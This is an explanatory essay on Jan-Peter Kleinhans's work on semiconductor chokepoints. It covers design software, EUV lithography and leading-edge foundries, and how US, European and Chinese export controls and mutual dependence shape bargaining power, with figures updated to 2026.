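# Jan-Peter Kleinhans on semiconductor chokepoints and mutual dependence

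## Who Kleinhans is and why no country makes advanced chips alone

Jan-Peter Kleinhans is a German policy analyst who treats semiconductors, the chips that store and process data in computers, phones and cars, as a matter of foreign and industrial policy. His central claim is that no country controls the whole value chain for advanced chips, which is all the steps and suppliers needed to make them, from design software to packaging. The main chip-producing countries therefore depend on one another, and Kleinhans thinks governments can turn that mutual dependence into bargaining power.

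Kleinhans came to semiconductors from network security. In 2014 he joined Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit technology-policy think tank in Berlin that renamed itself interface in 2024. He worked there on insecure connected devices and then, from 2018 to 2020, on whether governments could trust the vendors of 5G equipment. The 5G work showed him the strategic importance of semiconductors, according to a staff profile, interface's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*. From 2020 he led the think tank's research on them, first under the heading Technology and Geopolitics and later as the Global Chip Dynamics programme. The programme aims to support Europe's "continued relevance and indispensability" in the industry, according to interface's *Global Chip Dynamics*. Ministries and agencies of the Dutch, Finnish, German and Swedish governments helped pay for the early work.

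Kleinhans has since moved to the OECD, the Paris-based organisation that compiles economic data and advises its member governments on policy. The OECD's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a speaker page for a March 2026 event, lists him as a policy analyst in two divisions, one for digital connectivity and one for productivity and innovation. With Sabhyata Jha, a colleague in the science and technology directorate, he wrote the OECD's *The chip landscape* (December 2025), which maps the world's chip factories. The OECD is the paper's official author, so the findings are the organisation's and not his own. But because he helped produce them, they are not a fully independent check on his earlier work.

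Kleinhans set out the argument in three texts from his think-tank years. In *The global semiconductor value chain*, a primer for policymakers, Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020) concluded that firms had specialised so far in pursuit of efficiency that no country "comes even close" to self-reliance in chips. In *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kleinhans (2022) made a narrower claim to this body, which advises the US Congress: no region can control every production step and every necessary supply for cutting-edge chips. In *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, Kleinhans (2024) applied the idea to his own region, arguing that Europe needs Asian factories, that those factories need European machines and chemicals, and that this gives Europe "geopolitical leverage".

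### Production steps and suppliers

Making a chip takes three steps, beginning with design. Engineers lay out the chip's transistors, the tiny switches that do its work, and check the result in simulation. Design adds about half of a chip's total value, by the estimate Kleinhans used in his testimony, and it becomes dearer with each generation. Kleinhans and Baisakova put the cost of designing a chip for a 10-nanometre process at around $170 million in 2016, and for a 5-nanometre process at more than $540 million in 2020. (The nanometre figure is a rough label for how densely a process packs transistors. Smaller means newer and denser, and the newest processes are the "leading edge".)

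A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, a stage known as front-end manufacturing. Deposition machines put a layer of material on the wafer, lithography machines mark where the material should stay, and etching machines remove the rest. The cycle repeats many times. By 2022 the full process took more than 1,000 steps over more than twelve weeks, and used about 300 chemicals and over 50 types of equipment. A new 3-nanometre fab cost more than $20 billion, and equipment made up more than 70% of that.

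In the back-end step, a factory cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them so that they survive handling and connect to other parts. This step was long cheap and labour-intensive, and US and European firms moved much of it to Asia early. A new packaging line cost $100–200 million in 2018, a hundredth or less of what a leading-edge fab cost. The skill gap between packaging and fabrication is narrowing because combining several chips in one package can now improve performance, and some fabs do this advanced packaging themselves.

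Five supplier markets support these steps, and two of them serve design. Almost every designer of advanced chips designs and checks them with electronic design automation (EDA) software from three vendors based in the United States: Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA. Designers also license finished blocks of circuitry, which the industry calls IP, so that they don't have to design a USB connection or a processor core from scratch. Arm, a British firm that SoftBank of Japan bought in 2016, licenses the designs that smartphone processors are based on.

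The other three markets supply fabs with equipment, chemicals and wafers. The largest equipment makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies lead in chemicals, in which a fab may tolerate no more than one part per billion of impurities. Five companies sell about 90% of the world's silicon wafers, and two of them, both Japanese, sell more than half of the world's supply. Wafers account for only 5–10% of a fab's operating costs, but a fab can't make chips without them, so an input's price is a poor guide to how much a country depends on it.

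### Firms that do everything and firms that do one thing

Until the 1990s, most chip companies designed, made and packaged their own chips. Such companies are called integrated device manufacturers, and the model survives in memory chips and in analog chips, which handle physical signals such as radio waves or battery current. For other chips, the work is now split among "fabless" companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which only design chips, foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and specialist contractors, which package them. Apple, Amazon and Tesla now design chips too, but use them in their own products instead of selling them.

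Kleinhans and Baisakova illustrate the split with two American companies whose processors run the same software. Intel designs, makes and packages its processors mostly in-house. AMD designs its processors but has TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest foundry, make them, and a separate company, SPIL, packages the chips. AMD's engineers also need American design software, and TSMC's fab needs Dutch lithography machines, American etching tools, and chemicals and wafers from Japan.

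Intel depends on foreign suppliers even though it owns all three steps. Its fabs use the same foreign equipment, chemicals and wafers as TSMC's, and Kleinhans pointed out in 2022 that Intel had been buying some of its chips from TSMC for more than a decade.

The business model also affects who can use a country's factories, so a country may have a lot of capacity but none that its own designers can use. The OECD notes that any designer can order from a foundry, while an integrated manufacturer's fab serves only its owner. Most of the world's foundry capacity is in China and Taiwan, the only two economies where foundries account for more than half of domestic capacity. Fabs cannot easily replace one another either. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make advanced logic chips (processors and the like, on processes below 20 nanometres), 96% make nothing else, and a fab set up for analog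 or power chips cannot switch to advanced logic or memory.

### What each country holds and lacks

The primer's market shares are from 2019, so they need to be supplemented with newer figures from the OECD's factory data and two other sources. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025), a study from the ifo Institute in Munich that the chipmaker Infineon co-funded, traces 2022 trade in 72 chip-related products. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), a trade-press article, cites shares from a security think tank, the US chip industry's association and a consultancy. The table gives OECD capacity in 8-inch-equivalent wafers per month as of September 2025.

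| | Holds (primer, mostly 2019) | Lacks (primer) | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly all EDA software; largest share of chip design; three of the five biggest equipment makers | EUV machines; a leading-edge foundry; large packaging firms other than Amkor | Evertiq: 51% of design, 68% of EDA and IP, 47% of equipment, 10% of wafer fabrication, 3% of packaging |
| Taiwan | Over 50% of the foundry market (TSMC); 53% of contract packaging | Most equipment and chemicals; design software | OECD: first in advanced logic, 1.55 million wafers |
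| South Korea | Two of the three firms with 95% of the market for DRAM, computers' working memory; second-largest foundry | Equipment makers; a substantial fabless industry | OECD: first in commodity memory, 4.58 million wafers |
| Japan | Over 50% of silicon wafers; chemicals; equipment | More than a minor role in chip design | Hillrichs and Wölfl: largest trade surplus in equipment, 2022 |
| Europe | EUV machines; chemicals; car chips | High-volume leading-edge fabs; chip design at scale | OECD: EU sixth in total capacity, about 2 million wafers; Evertiq: 10% of design |
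| China | 15% of fabless sales; over 19% of contract packaging | Competitive equipment, EDA software and IP | OECD: first in mature logic, 4.23 million wafers; third in advanced logic, 0.39 million |

The columns measure different things. Most of the 2019 shares measure revenue by company, while the OECD measures capacity by fab location. The OECD also counts a fab's full capacity under every type of chip the fab can make, so it calls its chip-type figures rough indicators. Nationality is also hard to assign. One of the three "American" EDA vendors belongs to Siemens of Germany, and in 2020 an Abu Dhabi state investment company owned GlobalFoundries, which usually counts as a US foundry.

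Still, capacity and trade figures show much the same pattern. Five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) had 87% of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025, and none of them is strong in every row of the supply list. Hillrichs and Wölfl, who describe dependencies as "two-sided", found that South Korea, Taiwan and China together accounted for about half of all exports of finished chips, yet all three ran deficits in materials and equipment, which they bought largely from Japan, the United States and the Netherlands.

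Concentration varies a good deal from product to product. Hillrichs and Wölfl measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all exporters, which equals 1 for a monopoly and approaches 0 as suppliers multiply. Photographic plates scored 0.4, because Japan alone had more than 60% of world exports. Resistors, with twenty exporting countries, scored 0.06. These figures probably understate concentration at the leading edge, since customs categories group different versions of a machine or chip together. They also leave out design, because detailed data on trade in services is lacking.

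### A broad claim and a narrow one

The 2020 primer and the 2022 testimony have similar conclusions, but the primer's is stronger. It is that no country is even close to self-reliance in semiconductors in general. The testimony's conclusion covers only cutting-edge chips, which a country can't make alone if it lacks even one of the necessary machines.

The narrow claim fits the evidence well. The United States is the natural test case because it leads in design and software and came second in the OECD's count of advanced logic capacity, with 0.84 million wafers a month. Fabs planned or under construction there would add 0.62 million, bringing it close to Taiwan's present level. But those working at 5 nanometres or below need EUV machines from the Netherlands, and all of them need wafers and chemicals from markets that Japanese firms lead. If Evertiq's 3% is roughly right, most of the packaging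 would happen abroad too. China is further from making advanced chips alone, with about a quarter of Taiwan's advanced logic capacity and no access to EUV machines.

The broad claim is harder to defend today than it was in 2020 because of mature chips, the older kinds (roughly 40 nanometres and above) used in cars, appliances and power supplies. China now has the largest capacity in mature logic, analog and power chips. In 2022, Kleinhans told the commission about a US industry estimate that Chinese equipment makers could become self-reliant at 40 nanometres within a few years. None of this proves that China is self-reliant in mature chips. The OECD's data do not record who built the machines inside a Chinese fab, and the 2022 trade figures show large Chinese imports of equipment but do not separate tools for old processes from tools for new ones. "Not self-reliant" is still a fair description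 of every country, but "not even close" is doubtful for China in mature chips, so the narrow claim is the safer one to rely on.

Market shares show that no region controls the whole supply chain for cutting-edge chips. They cannot establish Kleinhans's stronger claim that no region can, because that depends on how hard it is for a newcomer to enter the most concentrated markets.

In his testimony, Kleinhans listed what every maker of cutting-edge chips needs: European lithography, Japanese photomasks and photoresists (the stencils and light-sensitive coatings used in lithography), American etching tools and software, and fabs in Taiwan or South Korea to bring them together. The list includes only the United States and its allies or partners, not China. As a group, they come much closer to holding the whole supply chain than any one of them does alone. At the leading edge, the group's members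 therefore depend on each other, while China depends on the group much more than the group depends on China.

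## How chokepoints form in design software, EUV lithography and leading-edge foundries

Markets for chip technology tend to lose suppliers as they mature. More than 20 companies sold silicon wafers in the 1990s, but by 2020 five dominated the market. The five chipmakers with the most factory capacity had 36% of the world's total in 2009 and 53% ten years later. Much of this is due to the rising cost of keeping up. Kleinhans and Baisakova note that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times more resources in 2020 than in 1970. A firm that misses one generation loses the sales it needed to pay for the next.

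Newcomers need customers as well as money, because much of the know-how comes from working with them. Equipment makers and fabs tune machines together on running production lines, so a toolmaker with no customers in volume production has no good way to find out what is wrong with its tools. Kleinhans and the China analyst John Lee describe how this held China back in a chapter on lithography for Tim Rühlig's *Reverse Dependency* (2024), a volume on China's reliance on European technology. Chinese fabs bought the best foreign machines to catch up with foreign rivals, which left Chinese toolmakers little chance to learn. That only began to change significantly around 2020.

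Customers also find it hard to switch foundries. Engineers design a chip for a specific manufacturing process, and moving it from Samsung's 7-nanometre process to TSMC's requires an almost complete redesign, which takes years for a cutting-edge chip. A new foundry therefore needs a process good enough to justify a redesign before it has the customers who would help it improve that process.

Analog chip makers don't need the newest processes, and the ten largest had only 62% of the market in 2019. In DRAM, where producers must match Samsung's pace, three firms had 95%. DRAM is a standard product that buyers can get from any of the three, so research costs and scale can concentrate a market even without lock-in.

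### Design software

Leading-edge chips contain tens of billions of transistors, far too many to arrange or check by hand. Synopsys, one of the three dominant vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software, said in 2019 that designers used its software for almost every chip at 12 nanometres and below.

EDA vendors spent more than 35% of their revenue on research in 2020, the highest proportion in the value chain (fabless chip designers typically spent 25%). They work with fabs and equipment makers on new processes still in development. A newcomer without that access would be writing software for a process it doesn't know well. The incumbents also buy companies and technologies they lack. Synopsys alone acquired more than 46 between 2010 and 2020.

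Everyone who designs advanced chips, including Chinese firms, depends on these design software vendors. When the United States cut off HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon found it almost impossible to design modern chips. The vendors in turn depend on the foundries, because design software that doesn't fit TSMC's newest process is of little use to a company that wants TSMC to make its chips.

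### EUV lithography

An EUV machine turns droplets of tin into plasma, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine uses this light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. The most advanced of these are immersion machines, which shine the light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines.

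A fab can make finer patterns without EUV by repeating the exposure and etching steps several times on an immersion machine. Kleinhans and Lee think this "multi-patterning" works at 7 nanometres and potentially at 5, but that smaller nodes require EUV. TSMC used no EUV in its first 7-nanometre process. Kleinhans and Baisakova called EUV essential for chips below 7 nanometres, which puts the boundary a little too high.

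ASML builds only about 15% of a lithography machine. The rest comes from some 5,000 suppliers, of which ASML considers 200 critical. Zeiss of Germany makes the optics and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. Some parts have only one supplier in the world. A rival would have to recreate this network or persuade the same firms to join a second one. ASML and its suppliers needed nearly three decades to make EUV work. Patents are another barrier. At the end of 2021, ASML and Zeiss held more than 750 families of EUV patents, more than the next nine holders combined.

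Nikon makes working immersion lithography machines but sold only nine in 2023, while ASML sold 125. Fabs are reluctant to mix the two makes because the layers of a chip then line up less precisely, which lowers the share of usable chips.

In 2020, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies building cutting-edge fabs. ASML depends on them too, since South Korea and Taiwan accounted for almost 64% of its sales in 2019. It opened a training centre for EUV engineers next to TSMC. ASML also depends on its own suppliers, because the only supplier of a part can stop production of the whole machine.

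### Leading-edge foundries

TSMC had 53% of the foundry market by revenue in 2021. In 2020, TSMC and Samsung were the only foundries offering processes of 7 nanometres or below. GlobalFoundries had stopped developing its own 7-nanometre process in 2018.

TSMC expected its 3-nanometre fab to cost about $19.5 billion. A company with that much money would still need to learn how to run the fab, and even experienced manufacturers regularly struggle when they introduce a new process. The company would also need chip designers to commit to its process years before they could sell any chips made with it.

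Kleinhans and Baisakova called TSMC "potentially the most critical single point of failure" in the value chain because almost all fabless designers of cutting-edge chips rely on it. If TSMC stopped production, these designers could turn only to Samsung, and they would have to redesign their chips first. Samsung would also need spare capacity, and Kleinhans reported in 2022 that the world's fabs had been running at more than 95% of capacity since December 2020.

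TSMC probably gets this title over ASML, which has no EUV competitor at all, because the damage from losing TSMC would spread faster. If ASML stopped selling machines, fabs would keep using the ones they have. Kleinhans and Lee expect that even without spare parts, fabs would take months to stop. If TSMC's fabs stopped, production would end at once. But TSMC can't run for long without foreign equipment, chemicals, wafers and design software.

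### Counting firms and counting governments

Kleinhans and Baisakova define a chokepoint as a technology or process step with only one or two suppliers in the world. EDA software has three, so it doesn't meet their definition, yet it is their leading example of an effective chokepoint. Their reason is that all the major vendors are based in the United States, so in this case they are counting governments rather than firms.

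Counting firms gives a different list of chokepoints from counting home governments. The table applies both tests to products that Kleinhans and his co-authors cover. A product meets the first test if it has no more than two suppliers, and the second if all its suppliers have the same home government.

| Product | Main suppliers | Home countries | One or two firms? | One government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
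| EUV machines | 1: ASML | 1: Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
| PC and server processors (x86) | 2: Intel, AMD | 1: United States | Yes | Yes |
| EDA software | 3: Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens EDA | 1: United States | No | Yes |
| Foundry services at 7 nm or below (2020) | 2: TSMC, Samsung | 2: Taiwan, South Korea | Yes | No |
| Immersion machines (2023) | 2: ASML, Nikon | 2: Netherlands, Japan | Yes | No |
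| DRAM (2019) | 3: Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 2: South Korea, United States | No | No |
| Silicon wafers | 5 with about 90% | 4: Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | No | No |

Whether to count firms or countries depends on the danger. For an earthquake, a fire or a bankruptcy, the number of firms and the number of places where they produce both matter. Having three EDA vendors offers some protection if one of them fails, but almost none against an American export ban, which can cover all three at once. The two leading-edge foundries are based in different countries, so a customer cut off by one government could in principle turn to the other foundry, but the loss of either firm would leave a monopoly.

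Even counting governments can be misleading, because governments can act together. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States all control exports of advanced immersion machines, so for a Chinese fab the two suppliers are effectively one source. A better definition would count the independent decisions it takes to cut a buyer off.

### Kleinhans and Lee on lithography

In 2024, Kleinhans and Lee examined whether Europe's chipmaking equipment is a strategic chokepoint for China and concluded that, for lithography, it broadly is. They expected Chinese fabs to keep needing European lithography machines in the medium to longer term, though much less for older generations than for immersion and EUV.

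Much of their evidence concerns Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company. The Chinese state has funded work on chipmaking equipment since the mid-2000s. Yet in 2024 the most advanced chipmaking machine SMEE advertised was for 90-nanometre production, which ASML had reached in 2003. SMEE had published tests of a prototype in 2011 but seemed to have sold only a handful of the machines. The media had reported that a 28-nanometre machine would arrive by the end of 2021, then 2022, then 2023.

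From 2019, companies announced or opened at least 22 fabs in China for 90- to 180-nanometre chips, the market SMEE was aiming at. But ASML's system sales to China rose from €1.54 billion in 2018 to €6.36 billion in 2023. Chinese suppliers did much better in other kinds of equipment. The combined revenue of the five largest, which do not include SMEE, roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022.

This is good evidence that SMEE was far behind, but weaker evidence of how far. Some Chinese fabs seem to have stockpiled foreign equipment, which would inflate ASML's sales whatever the quality of SMEE's machines. And the claim that fabs barely used those machines rests partly on anonymous managers and self-described insiders on social media.

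Kleinhans and Lee then estimated how likely entirely Chinese-made machines were to succeed in China by 2035. They thought a meaningful market share was "highly likely" or "very likely" for the two oldest generations. They considered it "likely" that the next generation, the 193-nanometre machines without immersion, would have entered the market. They rated a meaningful share for immersion machines "unlikely" and a production-ready EUV machine "highly unlikely".

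They urged caution about all these estimates. Chinese engineers now know that EUV can work, which ASML's engineers did not know when they started. Chinese researchers can take foreign DUV machines apart and study them. Huawei and several equipment makers have joined the effort, and none of them has a reason to announce a breakthrough. The test is also strict, since a machine with a few foreign parts would fail it but could still take sales from ASML.

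The volume's eleven other case studies cover subjects from quantum sensors to car chips, and Rühlig reports no other "hard chokepoint of the same quality" among them. Kleinhans co-wrote the introduction and two of the chapters, so this is not an independent assessment of his work. The finding still limits his argument in one respect, since Europe can't expect its other technological strengths to give it the same leverage over China.

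### The three chokepoints in 2026

Lithography has changed the most since then. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started mass-producing immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), citing another report based on unnamed sources, says the target is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and that the first will go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

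The numbers are small next to ASML's 130 a year, as James (2026) notes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The machines are also old by ASML's standards. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* (2026) reports that Chinese media compare them to a model ASML introduced in 2008, and that chipmakers will begin by testing them. SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are domestic and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

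None of this yet meets the conditions that Kleinhans and Lee set for immersion machines: commercial speed and reliability, enough accuracy for multi-patterning, and an entirely domestic supply chain. But production has begun nine years before their 2035 deadline, so their judgement that China was unlikely to succeed by then now looks too confident, at least if a machine with some foreign parts counts.

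Their EUV estimate has held up better. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, which it describes as 90% domestic. The prototype produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Commercial production requires far more power, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a 193-nanometre machine years earlier but that he had yet to hear of a fab using it in mass production.

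The situation in design software has probably changed less, though the evidence is thinner. In 2022, Kleinhans thought that Chinese vendors such as X-Epic and Primarius were unlikely to be viable substitutes "any time soon". The vendors have since gained one advantage, because local foundries have moved to more advanced processes and the vendors can learn more from them.

SMIC, the main example, had only just started 14-nanometre production in 2019, and Kleinhans and Baisakova thought its progress to 7 nanometres would depend largely on whether Washington blacklisted it. SMIC reached 7 nanometres despite US restrictions and without EUV machines, probably by a method much like TSMC's first 7-nanometre process. That is consistent with the 2020 primer's claim that EUV is essential only for chips smaller than 7 nanometres.

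TSMC has meanwhile extended its lead, with a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, which uses the same data. SMIC's closeness to Samsung in revenue is a poor guide to its technology. Its revenue grew by 20% in the quarter because laptop suppliers stocked up early, orders rose for the lesser chips used around AI processors, and a memory shortage raised demand and prices for flash chips. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres and below in the third quarter, including 8% from its new 2-nanometre process, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

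The locations of leading-edge foundries are changing more than the companies that run them. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, which puts some leading-edge capacity under a second government's jurisdiction but leaves it with the same company. Japan is backing a newcomer, Rapidus, which made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 but is still far from running a foundry with customers.

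In October 2020, Kleinhans and Baisakova predicted that the foundry landscape was "highly unlikely" to change significantly over the next 5 to 10 years. Six years later, they have been right that no newcomer would displace TSMC or Samsung, which are still first and second by revenue. They were less right about the balance between the two. TSMC has gone from about half of the market to nearly three-quarters, and Samsung is now barely ahead of SMIC. Their own account of why chip markets concentrate would have supported a bolder forecast that the leader would pull further ahead, as its sales paid for the next process and that process brought in more sales. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, says TSMC's revenue is on course to grow by 44% in 2026. The forecast runs until 2030, and a further rise in TSMC's share currently looks more likely than the arrival of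 a serious rival.

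## When dependence gives bargaining power and how using it can weaken it

A chokepoint gives a government leverage only while firms in the other country still buy the product. Washington can threaten a Chinese fab with the loss of its American etching machines, but the threat stops working once the fab has replaced them. Kleinhans told the US–China commission in 2022 that the United States and its allies can exploit chokepoints only if they and China still depend on each other in the long term.

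A dominant market position isn't enough to give a government bargaining power either. In their introduction to the 2024 volume on reverse dependency, Kleinhans and Rühlig write that a government should also check how hard it would be for a Chinese firm to enter the market, whether the buyer could make do with an older technology or buy from a third country, and whether the government could enforce a ban. Software is harder to stop at a border than machinery, and a European government would struggle to justify withholding medical scanners.

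### How withholding works and wears off

Cutting off a buyer can do severe damage at first. After the United States began restricting Huawei's supplies in 2019, Huawei's design subsidiary HiSilicon lost much of its business in smartphone chips. Part of that business went to UNISOC, another Chinese designer, whose share of the world market rose from less than 3% in 2019 to more than 10% in 2022. So the restrictions hurt Huawei much more than they hurt Chinese chip design as a whole. The market-share figures come from *Running on Ice*, a 2023 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group that Kleinhans and his colleague Julia Hess helped write. Other governments have used the same tool. ECIPE (2024), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, cites Japan's 2019 threat to control exports of chip materials to South Korea as a "copycat response".

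Buyers stockpile when they fear losing access. In early 2020, Chinese companies that feared they would be next began hoarding chips, materials and equipment, which Kleinhans thinks may have worsened the global chip shortage. Something similar happened with lithography machines. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of advanced immersion machines to China, but ASML could keep shipping them until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute.

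The seller loses revenue that pays for research. Kleinhans told the commission that China accounted for more than 30% of equipment sales, and that equipment makers spend 10–15% of their revenue on research while EDA vendors spend more than 30%. Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place*, an October 2022 note prepared with Kleinhans, estimated that new US controls would cost American equipment makers $1.4–3 billion a year (about 3–6% of their worldwide sales). At Kleinhans's ratios, that revenue would have paid for roughly $140–450 million of research. The firms could survive this, and in the short run they could sell some of the machines elsewhere. The estimated loss rose to $4.6–5.2 billion if Washington also cut off foreign-owned fabs in China.

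Finally, the buyer finds substitutes. The Chinese memory maker YMTC has reportedly worked closely with two Chinese makers of etching tools, AMEC and Naura, since the United States targeted it in 2022. That gives the toolmakers the demanding customer they had long lacked. Companies in third countries may look for substitutes too. ECIPE's *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation* warns that unilateral controls push non-American chip companies to replace American components, so initially strong controls lose their effect.

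### Minimal viable cooperation

To avoid this, Kleinhans proposed "minimal viable cooperation", the least trade with China that would keep it dependent on US and allied technology. He asked the commission whether it would rather have a Chinese chip industry that is mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that competes successfully in some markets and still relies heavily on Western technology. He ruled out an industry that was both weak and dependent, because he expected Chinese companies to grow stronger whatever the United States did.

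He framed this as a question, but his advice clearly favoured the second option. He wanted allied governments to keep critical positions mainly by "running faster", which meant funding research where their companies already led. He still supported export controls on technology with clear military uses.

He didn't say how much trade is the minimum, or in which products. This is a serious gap, because a machine that keeps a Chinese fab dependent also helps it make better chips. *Freeze-in-Place* goes a little further. Some US policymakers hoped to cripple China's own chip development and keep China buying American chips, which would build up leverage over time. Rhodium Group thought this could work only if Washington used its blacklist sparingly. Many of China's large technology companies design AI chips as well as consumer devices, and if Washington blacklisted them all, American firms would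 lose the customers on whom the leverage depends.

### What others need from China

China has leverage of its own in older chips. From the start of 2017 to early 2022, toolmakers shipped $94 billion of equipment to fabs in China, 2.6 times as much as to the United States. None of it was for cutting-edge processes, so it went into capacity for older chips. In 2023, Rhodium Group put China's share of world capacity at 27% for 20- to 45-nanometre processes and around 30% for 50 to 180 nanometres. In the 50- to 180-nanometre range, China was due to add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month over the next three to five years, and the rest of the world 1.1 million. American designers without fabs are especially exposed to this leverage, because the US fabs that make these chips belong almost entirely to integrated manufacturers.

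Kleinhans also pointed to packaging, where China's three leading contractors had 35% of the contract market, and to circuit boards, final assembly and rare earths. He warned the commission that a government would miss those last three if it looked only at semiconductors.

Beijing has since used several of these positions. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023, and seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a rule that would cover foreign-made goods containing more than a trace of Chinese rare earths. China does about 70% of the world's rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 93% of magnet production, according to Grosswald's *Semiconductor Sanctions and Military Technology*. In 2024 it restricted exports of antimony, another metal with military uses. Those exports fell by about 97% and prices roughly tripled.

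In 2022, *Freeze-in-Place* argued that Beijing had few ways to retaliate, because restricting raw materials would only drive buyers to other suppliers. A year later, Rhodium Group's *All In*, which Kleinhans also worked on, reported that Chinese retaliation was "on full display" but had done little to soften American policy. The 2022 note was probably right that buyers would turn to other suppliers but too optimistic about how quickly they could do so. Building mines and refineries takes years, and until they open, manufacturers need Chinese licences.

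The Nexperia dispute showed that packaging can be a chokepoint too. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, and Beijing responded by blocking exports from the company's packaging plant in China. In *The Limits of Leverage*, the blogger guywj takes this as proof that having useful companies can expose a country to more coercion, not less.

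Beijing, like Washington, risks weakening its bargaining power by using it. Catarata, a researcher at the consultancy Sinolytics, describes a Chinese policy of using supply chains to put pressure on other countries while trying to stay at the centre of those chains. Each new licensing rule makes it harder for China to stay there.

### Reverse dependency and the four levels of ambition

European policy concentrated on reducing Europe's reliance on China. Kleinhans and Rühlig thought this was necessary but could never go far enough, because full decoupling would cost more than anyone was willing to pay. They argued that Europe should also maintain "reverse dependencies" by keeping China in need of its technology, so that Chinese leaders would have too much to lose by acting against Europe's core interests.

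The obvious objection is that Russia invaded Ukraine despite its economic ties to Europe. Kleinhans and Rühlig concede that high costs don't guarantee deterrence. They also cite research finding that decoupling was costlier for Russia before the war than it would be for China now. This weakens their argument, because a smaller cost should deter less. They reply that the Chinese Communist Party still needs economic growth to justify its rule, and that mutual costs are "the best of all imperfect policy options" when decoupling isn't feasible.

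Their introduction also sets out four levels of ambition for Europe. The other consortium members applied these levels to their own subjects, so most of the volume's judgments about particular technologies are not Kleinhans's. The lithography ratings in the last column are his and Lee's.

| Level | Aim | Main drawback | Feasibility in lithography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat prevention | Keep technology with military uses from China | Gives no leverage beyond that aim | Low |
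| Ability to deny | Make a break so costly that China avoids acting against Europe's core interests | Leaves Europe vulnerable too, and assumes that China weighs costs rationally | Low |
| Ability to act | Stay far enough ahead to influence Chinese technology and related policy | Close cooperation also strengthens China | High |
| Curtailment | Limit or freeze Chinese development well beyond military technology | Lost sales, slower innovation and the highest risk of retaliation | High |

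The two more modest aims get the low ratings because of American policy. Both would require Europe to sell more freely than US and Dutch controls allow. With those controls in place, Kleinhans and Lee thought it highly unlikely that China would see any reason to stop developing its own machines.

The ability to deny is also the level closest to minimal viable cooperation. By 2024, then, Kleinhans's preferred approach was already hard to carry out in the market where Europe was strongest.

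### The case for the largest possible lead

The Biden administration had chosen the opposite approach. In 2022 its National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025) from EUISS, the EU's security-policy institute. That October, the administration restricted exports to China of AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, and of the software and machines needed to make advanced processors and memory.

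The best argument for using the leverage now is that China was pursuing self-reliance well before the Huawei ban. The Chinese state launched a programme to replace foreign chipmaking equipment in the mid-2000s, published a national plan for the chip industry in 2014, and added the Made in China 2025 strategy a year later. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever others do, holding back only lets China buy the machines it learns from, and preserves leverage that will be gone by the time anyone needs it. Even a temporary delay is worthwhile if the technology matters most in the next few years. *All In* describes the policy as a bet that time and innovation are on the American side.

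Some of the evidence supports the bet. By some estimates, YMTC had almost 5% of world flash memory sales before the 2022 controls. The controls and a blacklisting that December then knocked it out of the competitive market for advanced flash chips. State-backed funds gave it $7 billion, but the money did little to help it find tools and software that contained no American technology. Steinfeld (2025) also judges that the controls have significantly affected China's chip industry.

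In 2023, however, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, presumably made by SMIC. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that China was still behind but that the gap had shrunk despite the controls. An essay in *American Affairs* goes further, arguing that the American chokepoint strategy has failed.

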